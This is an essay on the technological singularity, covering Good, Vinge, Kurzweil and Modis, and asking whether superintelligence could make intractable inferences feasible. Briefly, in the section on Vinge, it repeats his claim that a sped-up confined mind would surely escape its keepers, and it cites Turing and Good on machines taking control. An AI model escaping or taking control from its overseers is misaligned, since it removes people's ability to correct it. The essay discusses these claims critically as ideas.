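# The Technological Singularity and the Claim That Superintelligence Will Make Intractable Inference Feasible

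## The singularity and what makes an inference intractable

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes technology change too fast or too deeply for present models to forecast. Most versions involve a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans at practically every cognitive task. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea, and both expected the singularity within decades.

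People who predict the singularity often also claim that superintelligent minds, with vast data and computing power, would work out what no one can work out now, such as the physical law behind a handful of observations, the best answer among an exponentially large number of candidates, or the personality of someone who died three centuries ago. Each example raises the question of what a far greater intelligence could work out from the evidence we already have.

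### From von Neumann to Good

The word "singularity" entered the subject in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) about his friend and colleague. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. He gave the idea only one sentence.

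Both men would have heard a technical meaning in the phrase. Close to an essential singularity, a mathematical function comes as near as you like to every possible number, so no value at the point itself makes sense and no one can extend the function smoothly through it. On the next page Ulam describes von Neumann's forecasts of political events as "a sort of analytic continuation", which is the technique of extending a function from a region where it is known into one where it isn't. An essential singularity is a place where that technique fails. (Ulam adds that von Neumann's wartime guesses were mostly right, and that the new calamity he expected almost immediately after 1945 never came.)

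Ulam did not mention superhuman machines in his sentence. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, thought that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, and von Neumann's 1955 *Fortune* essay, *Can We Survive Technology*, fits that reading. In it, he worried that the world had become too small and too badly organized for its technology.

In 1951 Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that at some stage we should expect them to take control. According to the timeline in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*, the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, was describing a specific mechanism for this by 1959. The version people now cite is Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Most of that paper concerns the brain and how it might represent meaning, and Good guessed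 that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".

*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) quotes Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Vinge's quotation keeps this proviso, which Chalmers's leaves out. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century.

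Chalmers supplies a step that Good left implicit. Suppose people build a machine that is better than any person at designing machines. It can then design a machine better than the best one people can design. Since people designed the first machine, it can design one better than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor.

This argument gives good support for a sequence of improvements but weaker support for an explosion. It depends on intelligence being comparable across systems, which Chalmers admits is an assumption. It also depends on the machines doing what they are capable of. Chalmers calls anything that stops them a "defeater", such as a war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. The argument also doesn't establish how large each improvement will be. If each generation gains half as much as the one before, every generation still improves, but the total gain never exceeds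 twice the first gain.

### Three senses of "singularity"

In 1983, Vinge first used the word "singularity" for the arrival of superhuman minds, and within a couple of decades people were using it for incompatible predictions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, sorted these predictions into three schools in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and identified a modest core claim and a much stronger one for each.

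The accelerating-change school, which Yudkowsky associates with Kurzweil, holds that technological change speeds up further change. Change is faster today than it was 500 years ago, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. In its strong form, the claim is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when future inventions, including AI, will arrive.

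Vinge himself used "singularity" to mean a horizon beyond which the future is hard to predict. He argued that human brains have produced all social and technical progress so far, and that the future will become different in kind once something smarter takes over. He wrote of science-fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future". The strong form of this claim is that nobody can predict anything beyond the wall, because knowing what a superhuman mind would do requires being at least as smart. Good expressed a similar doubt when he wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

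The intelligence explosion is Good's mechanism. Yudkowsky compares its strong form to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. At an average of 0.9, one improvement leads to ten in all, including itself, and the process dies out, while at 1.1 it continues until it meets some physical limit. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* has since divided this sense into an explosion that better software could drive alone, one that also needs better chip technology, and one that needs better chip production as well.

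Chalmers takes Good's mechanism as the core meaning of "singularity", and also describes a very strict sense in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. If computers double in speed every two years of their designers' working time, and the designers are programs running on those computers, then the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. As Chalmers notes, physics rules out the infinite case, though it may still allow speeds and intelligences far above ours.

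Yudkowsky complained that people mix these senses together. The core claims support one another, but the strong ones conflict. For example, extending Moore's law (the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years) past the arrival of superhuman AI to 2099 means predicting what a superhuman mind will do, which the strong horizon claim rules out. It also assumes that progress will keep its old pace after faster minds take over the research, which contradicts the strong explosion claim.

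The claim about inference contains a similar conflict. Anyone who says that a superintelligence will recover a dead person's character, or infer a law of nature from three data points, is predicting what lies beyond Vinge's wall. Someone who holds the strong horizon claim cannot consistently make that prediction. I think most readers would agree that the way to resolve the conflict is to weaken the strong claim. A weak chess player cannot predict a champion program's next move, but can predict that it will probably win and that, because the rules bind every player, its bishops will stay on the diagonals. If mathematics or the surviving evidence limits an inference, those limits also bind every reasoner, and people can study them now.

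### What an inference is

Inference means working out something unobserved, such as a law, a past event or a future state, from what someone has observed. The standard account of how to do it with uncertain evidence is Bayes' rule. A reasoner starts with a prior, which is the probability given to a hypothesis before the new evidence comes in, and then adjusts it according to how well the hypothesis predicts that evidence. In symbols, with H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence:

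P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H | E) is the probability of H once E is known, P(E | H) is the probability of seeing E if H is true, P(H) is the prior probability of H, and P(E) is the overall probability of seeing E, whichever hypothesis is true.

Suppose someone finds an unsigned letter in an old house. Of every 100 letters sent from the house, the daughter wrote 20 and a clerk wrote 80, so the prior for the daughter is 20%. The letter has "shew" instead of "show", a spelling the daughter used in 90% of her letters and the clerk in 15% of his. Out of 100 letters, then, 18 of the daughter's and 12 of the clerk's have the old spelling. The probability that the daughter wrote this one is 18 out of 30, or 60%. A second, independent clue that favored her just as strongly would raise it to 90%.

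If the clerk also wrote "shew" 90% of the time, the count would be 18 letters against 72, and the probability would stay at 20%. The spelling would then not help identify who wrote the letter, and no amount of calculation would change that. A question is underdetermined when the available data allow several different answers in this way.

Priors bring their own problems. Gizmodo's *Why a Superintelligent Machine May Be the Last Thing We...* reports that Good, a committed Bayesian, gave the existence of God a small positive probability because no evidence could have moved him from a prior of zero. Laplace gives a simpler example in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), the probability of getting at least one head in two throws of a coin. D'Alembert counted three cases, since a head on the first throw settles the matter: head, tail then head, and tail then tail. Two of the three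 include a head, so his answer was 2/3. Laplace pointed out that the first case is twice as probable as either of the others, which makes four equally possible cases and an answer of 3/4. D'Alembert had calculated correctly from his assumptions, so a faster calculator using them would only have reached 2/3 sooner. Correcting the error required a better idea, not more data or computing power.

### Laplace's intelligence and four obstacles

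The boldest claims about superintelligence resemble another passage in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*. Laplace imagines an intelligence that knows all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it at one instant, and that is vast enough to analyse these data. It could describe the movements of the largest bodies and the lightest atom in a single formula. Nothing would be uncertain to it, and "the future, as the past, would be present to its eyes".

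In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson trace to this picture a common, often unstated assumption that a superintelligence's power would be practically unbounded. The reasoning is that if the world is that predictable, a clever enough mind should be able to exploit the regularity everywhere. But Laplace gives his intelligence the complete laws of nature and the exact state of every particle. Only his last condition, the capacity to analyse them, concerns how intelligent it is. A superintelligence on Earth would start with what people have measured and kept. Laplace thought that the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from the intelligence he described.

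An inference is intractable when it is solvable in principle but out of reach in practice. At least four different obstacles can put it there:

- Too much computation: 100 yes-or-no unknowns have about 1.3 × 10^30 combinations, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need some 40,000 years to get through them.
- Data that do not contain the answer: two people talked in a closed room in 1750, and no trace survives of what they said.
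- Chaotic growth of error: a forecaster wants to know whether it will rain on one particular town three months from today.
- The need for a new experiment: a chemist wants to know whether a molecule that no one has yet made will damage the human liver.

More computing power directly helps only with the problem of the 100 unknowns, where the reasoner already has all the information that determines the answer and only has to compute it. A faster machine computes it sooner, and a better algorithm may avoid most of the computation, but no known algorithm is fast on all large cases of the problems that computer scientists call NP-hard.

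The conversation in the closed room poses the same problem as the clerk's spelling. If two different conversations would have left the same evidence, Bayes' rule leaves the reasoner's prior odds between them unchanged. The prior may still be a good one. A mind that knew a great deal about the eighteenth century might say that the two people probably talked about money, and it might be right more often than any historian. But its answer would describe what people like these two tended to discuss, and could easily be mistaken for a recovery of what they said.

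The precision of the data limits weather prediction. The atmosphere is chaotic, which means that small uncertainties grow exponentially with time. Heninger and Johnson report that atmospheric simulations do well for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on local climate records. Bigger computers have improved short-range forecasts, but once measurement errors dominate, further calculation mostly carries those errors forward.

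Unlike the closed-room question, the liver question can be answered by experiment. The experiment takes time and material, since cells and patients respond at their own pace. If the chemist knew the relevant laws well enough, a simulation could replace the experiment, and much of Vinge's hope rests on substitutions of this kind. The obstacle would then be computation, and more computing power would help. The four obstacles therefore overlap in practice, and a single hard question can run into several of them.

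Intelligence also differs from computing power. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) adopt Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used, so if two systems get equal results, the one that uses fewer resources is more intelligent. A superintelligence in this sense could help indirectly with all four obstacles, for example by noticing a clue that everyone had overlooked or choosing one experiment that makes ten others unnecessary. How much it helps depends on the returns to intelligence, which are how much a result improves with more or better thinking when everything else is held fixed. These returns can be small because a task is too easy or too hard. In Heninger and Johnson's example, people already play tic-tac-toe almost perfectly, so a superintelligence has little to add. Other tasks are so hard that a superintelligence could not do them well either.

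### Two separate claims

The forecast that superintelligence will come soon is easy to confuse with the conditional claim that a superintelligence, if it existed, would make currently intractable inferences feasible.

The forecasts have a mixed record. Good's deadline was 2000. In 1996 Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, but he later abandoned that estimate. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Chalmers, writing in 2010, would have been surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100. Evidence about such dates comes from the history of computing and the pace of AI research.

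The conditional claim needs different evidence, about how hard particular problems are and what particular records contain. It could fail even if every forecast came true, because an intelligence explosion requires only that machines far outperform people, which they could do without solving every problem that people cannot. Chalmers's standard for superintelligence is a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Such a system could transform science and industry while the conversation of 1750 remained unrecoverable.

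Even if superintelligence is centuries away or never arrives, it could still be true that a superintelligence would find a law of physics in data already in an archive. Some of these inferences may not require superintelligence. An ordinary program with a better algorithm can complete a search that looked hopeless, and newly found letters can answer a question about their owner that no reasoning from the older records could have answered.

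## Vinge's argument from faster thought and simulation

Vinge first put his idea into print in January 1983, in a short column for the magazine *Omni*. He had used the term on a scientific panel the year before. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reproduces the main passage. Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He added that a science-fiction writer who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war along the way to keep the world intelligible.

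In the 1993 essay, Vinge used an analogy with evolution to explain why he expected the change to come so quickly. The analogy amounts to a claim about inference.

### From natural selection to simulation

Natural selection works by trial and error in the real world. If thicker fur helps a fox survive the winter, foxes with thicker fur leave more offspring, and the species adapts over many generations. In Vinge's phrase, "the world acts as its own simulator". He thinks animals can also solve problems and make inventions, but often no faster than natural selection does.

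People can run the test in their heads. Someone who wants to cross a stream on a fallen branch can picture it snapping and look for a thicker one, without first falling in. Vinge thought this lets us solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could.

The ability to imagine "what-if's" had already made humans very different from other animals. Vinge expected machines to run these simulations far faster than a brain can, which would make the world equally different from the human past.

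The person at the stream has inferred something she never observed, that the branch would break, from what she knows about wood and her own weight. Her mental test can replace a real one only if it gives the same result. If she wrongly believes that rotten wood is strong, she will fall in, even if she can imagine the crossing a million times faster. Natural selection avoids this problem because it happens in the world itself and needs no model of it.

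A hypothetical example shows how much a simulation's accuracy matters. Suppose chemists have a million candidate molecules, and 100 of them would cure a disease. Their simulation passes 99 of those 100, but it also passes 1% of the useless ones, or 9,999 molecules. About one in a hundred of the molecules that pass will work, which is about a hundred times better than picking at random and would save a great deal of laboratory time. But if a faster computer runs the same simulation on a billion similar molecules, about 99 out of every 100 that pass will still be useless. The chemists need a better model or real tests to improve on that.

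The economist Robin Hanson organized a debate on Vinge's ideas in 1998. He reports in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did. On the email list where the debate continued, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) argued about the simulation step. Hal Finney, a programmer, pointed out that machine simulations could also be larger, more detailed and more realistic than anything a human mind can manage. His example was Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which could look at billions of positions. Chess is an unusually favorable case, though, because a program can contain all of its rules without error, and nobody has a comparable set of rules for the human liver.

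Hanson doubted that faster thinking leads so directly to faster progress. Progress had sped up enormously over the previous hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and computers had become vastly faster over the twentieth century without much increase in the rate of progress. Finney replied that computers might have to pass some threshold before they made a difference. That is a fair answer to the point about computers, since those of 1998 could do arithmetic for a scientist but not the scientist's job. The point about brains is harder to answer, because it suggests that much of progress comes from something other than the speed of individual minds.

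### Four routes and two kinds of superhumanity

Vinge saw four ways to reach superhuman intelligence, and he took their number as a further reason for confidence:

- Someone builds a computer that is "awake" and smarter than people.
- A large computer network "wakes up" together with its users.
- The link between person and computer becomes so close that the user counts as superhuman.
- Biologists improve the human brain itself.

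Vinge used "intelligence amplification" for work on networks and interfaces that makes people more capable. He thought it was very likely a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. Even in 1993, he wrote, someone with a Ph.D. and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. He suggested letting teams of people and computers into chess tournaments, and he discussed wiring computers directly to the brain. A link of only 100 bits per second would help stroke patients, while a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million.

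So far, pure AI has advanced faster relative to brain implants than Vinge expected. Chess players tried the mixed human-computer teams he suggested, but programs are now so strong that a human partner seems to add little.

Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-like mind that runs faster, while "strong superhumanity" is a different and more capable kind of mind, which he found hard to describe.

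His example of the weak kind was a mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers. In one week of outside time, it would live through a million weeks, or about 19,000 years. Vinge used the example to argue that nobody could keep such a mind locked up. He compared it to a person shut in a house, with only a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He thought this person would surely find a way out over years of their own time.

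The same speed-up leaves the prisoner with plenty of time to think but very little new evidence, because events outside still happen at their normal pace. If one of the masters takes a minute to answer a question, the prisoner waits nearly two years. If the answer requires a week-long experiment, the prisoner waits 19,000 years.

Vinge's best-known example, a dog's mind running very fast, shows another limit of speed. He asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. At a million-fold speed-up, those years would take less than nine hours, and the dog would presumably spend them on its usual interests. In the NASA symposium version of *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) adds that a dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it first. In that case, speed would multiply a new ability that came from the rewiring.

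A sped-up human mind should achieve much more than a sped-up dog mind. About 19,000 years ago, people with brains much like ours were hunting with stone tools, and their descendants worked out calculus and genetics without any great change in the brain. But that took a huge number of minds, new generations, and constant contact with the world. A single mind might run out of new ideas. Vinge wrote that a mind of fixed capacity would look like "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years. At the million-fold speed he describes, 3,000 years would pass in a little over a day.

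Weak superhumanity would therefore help most with inferences that people already know how to make but don't have time for, such as comparing the handwriting in every letter in a national archive. It would also shorten brute-force searches. The 40,000-year search through 100 yes-or-no unknowns would take about two weeks at a million times the speed, but with 20 more unknowns it would take about 40,000 years again.

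A strongly superhuman mind might see that the search was unnecessary, or think of a hypothesis that no person would. Many of the boldest claims about inference depend on such a mind. Vinge complained that most speculation about superintelligence was only about the weak kind.

### What anyone can say about the far side of the wall

Strong superhumanity is also why Vinge describes an "opaque wall" across the future. In a 1995 *Wired* piece, excerpted by Elon University, he said that things would be "completely unknowable beyond that point". Taken literally, this would mean that no one can predict what a superintelligence will or won't infer. It would also undermine Vinge's own forecast of faster progress through simulation, which describes what happens after that point.

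Vinge retreated from this position in a 1998 reply to his critics. He now claimed only that superhuman intelligence could plausibly arrive if technical progress continued for another few years, and that the progress that followed would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. His intuition still favored the stronger version, but he admitted he had no "killer argument" for it.

Vinge also accepted some limits. He had suggested that any goal a human could state and objectively measure would be attainable after the singularity. The physicist Michael Nielsen replied that any intelligence would face limits, such as the apparent impossibility of signalling faster than light, and Vinge agreed that some clear goals are out of reach. He told another critic that he did not expect superhumans to work out first causes or to compute effectively with infinite numbers.

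Finney and colleagues offered a different reason to doubt the wall. Even if we understood a superintelligence no better than insects understand us, as people often say we would, we might still predict a few simple things about it. A butterfly treats a human as a large animal to avoid, and this very crude model often works. Lice and cockroaches have prospered alongside us without understanding anything we do.

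Weak superhumanity sets a minimum for what a superintelligence could infer, because we know roughly what human methods can do and can ask what they would do with far more time. The maximum is set by mathematics and the surviving evidence, which limit every reasoner. For example, a superintelligence trying to find a law of physics from three measurements should do at least as well as a good team of physicists who had centuries to think about them. Vinge's argument gives no way to estimate how close to the maximum a strongly superhuman mind could get.

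### Vinge's dates and his signs of failure

Vinge based his dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. After a friend pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results within thirty years, he committed to the range of 2005 to 2030.

The range depends heavily on how much computing a brain does. At a 1992 workshop Vinge described, most participants expected computers to match the brain in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain, and another thought the gap might be as large as a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years from 1992, a thousandfold gap closes by about 2012 and a ten-billionfold gap by about 2058. Even then, someone has to write the software, which Vinge expected to involve "lots of false starts".

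The early end of his range has held up, since no such intelligence appeared before 2005. The late end is still about four years away. As of October 2026, machines outperform people at many separate tasks, but nobody has shown one that surpasses us in every intellectual and creative respect, which was Vinge's standard in 2007. In the symposium abstract, he predicted more boldly that we would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023, and that the human era would end "shortly after", which it has not.

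In 1993 Vinge also described what we would see if the singularity never came. The main sign would be hardware performance leveling off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex chips. The world would have very powerful computers, but nothing would "wake up", and progress would end in a golden age. This mostly didn't happen. Processor clock speeds did stall in the mid-2000s, mainly because faster chips ran too hot, but manufacturers kept raising total performance by using many processors at once. People still dispute whether any machine is "awake".

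As one sign of success, Vinge also expected automation to take over increasingly high-level jobs until it caused true technological unemployment. AI systems now do some high-level work, including programming, but lasting mass unemployment had not appeared by late 2026.

By 1998 Vinge saw software as the most likely obstacle to a Singularity, and he ranked "no Singularity" as the second most probable outcome. He imagined a rule, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the best achievable software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. Increasing hardware power from a thousand units to a million would then only double what the software could do. He said he wasn't claiming the rule was true.

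Vinge suggested a way to tell which future was coming. If programmers were still building large systems with deterministic methods, he would bet against the singularity. If they turned to unpredictable, more biological methods, the singularity was likely, and in ten or fifteen years people might describe the most powerful systems in animal terms. This was a good forecast. Neural networks, which learn from examples and whose makers often cannot explain their behavior, began to dominate image recognition in 2012 and now underlie the leading AI systems. They get around the obstacle he feared most, but their success doesn't establish that an intelligence explosion will follow.

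Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, worked out the failure in more detail, although he still thought the singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe. In what he called the "Age of Failed Dreams", ever larger software projects collapse, customers stop wanting faster chips because no one can use them properly, and research on new hardware dries up. People are left with very large databases and no software to exploit them. By late 2026, however, AI companies' demand for chips was enormous, and software had begun to exploit the databases. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, learned from a public archive of structures that biologists had spent decades filling. Large software projects still fail, but Vinge had warned in 1998 that some would also fail on the way to a singularity.

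The talk then described three futures without a singularity. According to the summary in the Long Now Foundation's *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), one ended in nuclear war and another in a long, peaceful golden age with about three billion people. Vinge thought the third was the most probable. In this "Wheel of Time", civilization repeatedly collapses and recovers, and archaeologists and "software dumpster divers" become heroes for recovering lost tools. All three futures begin after hopes for a singularity have failed, so it is too early to judge them. Vinge joked that in 2040 elderly nerds would wander around their retirement homes asking where the Singularity is.

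## Kurzweil's argument from exponential growth in computing

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor whose early products included a machine that reads print aloud to blind people. He had noticed that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, so he started charting the speed and price of computers. By the late 1990s he had turned the charts into a general theory of progress and was using them to forecast when machines would match people. Vinge also based his dates on hardware, but Kurzweil gave figures for particular years, which anyone can check.

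### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that technology improves exponentially because people use each generation of tools to build the next. For example, engineers design new chips on computers that run on the old ones, so every improvement helps the next one arrive sooner. As computers become better value, people also spend more on developing them, and this second feedback loop increases the rate of growth itself.

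Every technology eventually reaches its limits, and Kurzweil's law then depends on a new one replacing it. By his count, the integrated circuits of Moore's law were the fifth technology to sustain the growth of computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 bought on 49 machines from the twentieth century. The figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001. He expected that chip makers would run out of ways to shrink transistors by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, would come next.

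Four successful handovers from one computing technology to the next are a fair reason to expect a fifth, but they don't guarantee that a replacement will always exist. A discussion on the LessWrong forum, *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near*, includes the example of top speeds in aerospace, which rose exponentially until we got into space and then stopped rising. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil had picked points that fit the curves he wanted. Kurzweil replied that the trends became clearer as he added more machines. That is a good answer for computers, but not for technology in general, where someone still has to decide which technologies to count.

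Kurzweil's figures for technology in general are much looser. He says the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Counting each decade at its final rate gives 20,460 years, while smooth doubling gives about 14,800. More importantly, nobody has a unit for "a year of progress", whereas calculations per second per dollar are measurable.

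### A merger of people and machines

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) describes the Singularity as a period in which technology changes so fast, and affects people so deeply, that it irreversibly transforms human life. He expects people and machines to merge, and would still call the result human. Billions of "nanobots", robots about the size of a blood cell or smaller, would travel through the brain's capillaries and connect its neurons to computers. The biological part of a person's intelligence would stay roughly fixed while the machine part at least doubled every year, so the machine part would soon do most of the thinking.

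Vinge considered merging humans with machines only one of several routes to greater minds, and he claimed that we cannot foresee what follows their arrival. Kurzweil expects growth to continue without a break, but to become so steep that it looks vertical to people without implants. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) compared the Singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard but not impossible to see past. He can therefore predict what follows the Singularity without contradicting himself, as he would if he accepted Vinge's strong claim.

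### The calculations behind 2023 and 2049

Kurzweil gives his mathematics in an appendix to the 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). He writes V for the computing power that a fixed sum buys and W for the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

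Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge therefore grows exponentially, like money earning compound interest, as W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t). Kurzweil also assumes that spending on computers, N, grows exponentially and multiplies the rate of learning, so that dW/dt = c₂NV. The percentage growth rate of knowledge then rises exponentially too, which he calls double exponential growth.

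The argument depends mostly on the second equation, in which doubling the computing power doubles the rate at which new knowledge is produced. If doubling that rate took four times the computing power, then with constant spending, knowledge would grow only as the square of time, and its percentage growth would fall every year. If the feedback is stronger than Kurzweil assumes, for example dW/dt = W², knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil works through this case and rejects it because the resources of matter and energy seem finite. Only evidence about actual research, not the equations themselves, can establish how strong the feedback is.

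To turn the growth into dates, Kurzweil needs a figure for the brain. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. The appendix uses 10^16, an estimate of what it would take to reproduce the functions of every brain region. Ten billion human brains would then need 10^26. Kurzweil fitted this formula to the twentieth-century machines, where S is the number of calculations per second for $1,000:

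S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 2023, 3.4 to the power 1.23 is about 4.5, and 6 × 4.5 − 11 is 16, so $1,000 should buy the computing power of one human brain. For 2049, the same steps give 26, which corresponds to the combined computing power of all human brains on Earth. Kurzweil's dates have varied a little, and *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (Scientific American, 2008) puts the two thresholds at about 2020 and 2055.

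The brain estimate may be far too low. Kurzweil says that simulating the important details of every neuron and connection would take about 10^19 calculations per second, a thousand times more. He thinks such errors matter little, and under his formula $1,000 would buy that much computing power by about 2031, only eight years later. But if computing power per dollar simply doubled every two years, a thousandfold error would mean a 20-year delay.

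The 2049 date is even more sensitive to the assumed doubling time. Meeting it requires a ten-billion-fold improvement in the 26 years from 2023, or a doubling about every nine months. At one doubling every two years, the same improvement would take until about 2089.

### What $1,000 bought in 2023

Kurzweil uses constant dollars, and $1,000 in 2005 had about the buying power of $1,560 in 2023. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics processor released in late 2022 for $1,599, is close to that price. Its speed depends on numerical precision, the number of binary digits it uses to represent each number. The last column shows when Kurzweil's formula reaches the same speed.

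| Precision | Peak operations per second | Shortfall from 10^16 | Year on Kurzweil's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 8.3 × 10^13 | about 120 times | 2016 |
| 8-bit floating point | 6.6 × 10^14 | about 15 times | 2019 |
| 4-bit integers | 1.3 × 10^15 | about 8 times | 2020 |

Kurzweil didn't say how many bits a calculation should have, but he said in 2001 that his figures from 2000 onward assumed simple neural-network calculations, at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. The lower precisions therefore seem the fairer test. At those precisions, his forecast was three or four years too early. His formula implied a more than two-million-fold improvement between 2001 and 2023, so missing by a factor of 8 to 15 is a good result.

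The gap widened with Nvidia's next top gaming card, the RTX 5090, which came out in early 2025 at $1,999. It was about 27% faster at 8-bit precision but cost 25% more, so a dollar bought almost the same computing power as before, while the formula predicted nearly five times as much. One generation of gaming cards is weak evidence, and demand from AI companies may have pushed up prices. Still, growth slowed over this generation, whereas Kurzweil's 2049 date depends on it accelerating.

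Peak speed also leaves out memory. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes. Kurzweil estimates that the human brain has 100 trillion connections, and storing one byte for each would take about 4,000 of these cards.

### From computing power to knowledge

Kurzweil calls fast hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level intelligence and says the software matters more. He thinks the most compelling way to get that software is to copy the brain. Researchers could freeze a brain, cut it into very thin slices and record every neuron and connection. Later, nanobots could scan a living brain from inside, which he expected to be possible by around 2030.

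Kurzweil argues that the brain's design can't be hopelessly complicated, because the genome that specifies it holds only about a billion bytes, or perhaps 100 million without repeated sequences. But this measures only the plan for a newborn's brain, and he says experience increases the brain's complexity more than ten-million-fold. A short set of instructions can also produce something very hard to understand.

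Faster computers help to assemble brain scans and run the resulting model, but the scans themselves require tissue, microscopes and measurements of how living connections behave. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. The human brain has several hundred thousand times as many. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, predicted a "complexity brake", in which each advance in understanding the brain makes the next one harder.

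Kurzweil hopes to simulate the rest of biology too. In one of his examples, researchers in San Diego connected electronic neurons to real ones from spiny lobsters, and the mixed network behaved the same way as an entirely biological one. This comparison with living cells was good evidence that their mathematical model of the neurons was reasonably accurate. Anyone simulating a human liver would have to make similar comparisons before trusting the results.

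Machines can also share what they learn by copying it, which people cannot do with knowledge such as French. Kurzweil's team spent years training one computer to recognize speech, using thousands of hours of recordings. Anyone else could then download the trained patterns in seconds.

Copying knowledge between machines doesn't create any, so the benefit depends on what data the machines have. A million machines with the same archive have no more evidence than one machine with that archive. If they have different data, pooling it can make a new inference possible. For example, if a drug harms one patient in 10,000, a doctor who prescribes it to 2,000 people will probably never see a case, but a network of machines that follows ten million patients taking it should record about 1,000. The extra evidence comes from the patients, and computing power helps to find the pattern in it. Kurzweil's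 plan to recreate his dead father likewise depends on what records survive.

### Modis and the S-curve

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis thinks that Kurzweil has mistaken the early part of an S-curve for an exponential. In Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, one example is a population of rabbits in a fenced field. The more rabbits there are, the faster they multiply, until grass runs short and their number levels off. The usual formula for this is the logistic function:

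X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

M is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint, and α sets the steepness. Long before the midpoint, the curve is almost identical to an exponential. When it reaches 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 15% too high, a difference most people would notice. Kurzweil says technology is approaching the "knee" of its curve, where growth becomes explosive. Modis places this knee at roughly the 13% stage, which would leave room for only about sevenfold further growth, or up to fourteenfold in his historical examples.

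This estimate assumes that the curve has already begun to depart from an exponential. If the data still match an exponential to within 1%, the same formula puts today's level below 1% of the ceiling, leaving room for at least hundredfold growth. Modis also concedes that exponentials have no real knee, since where the knee appears depends on the scale of the graph.

Kurzweil had replied to this kind of objection in 2001. He agrees that each technology follows an S-curve, but says that a new one starts as the old one flattens, so the chain as a whole keeps growing exponentially. Modis answers that the whole chain sits inside a larger S-curve, which also flattens. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis (2011) adds that periods of slow growth separate successive S-curves.

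Kurzweil and Modis both accept that growth must eventually stop, but they disagree about when. Kurzweil thinks physical limits on computation will become an issue within a couple of centuries. The early part of a growth curve is a poor guide to when growth will stop, as Modis's own work on world population shows. He gets about 9 billion people by 2040 when he fits an S-curve to growth since 1950, but a ceiling of 1.75 trillion in 2700 when he uses data going back to the time of Christ.

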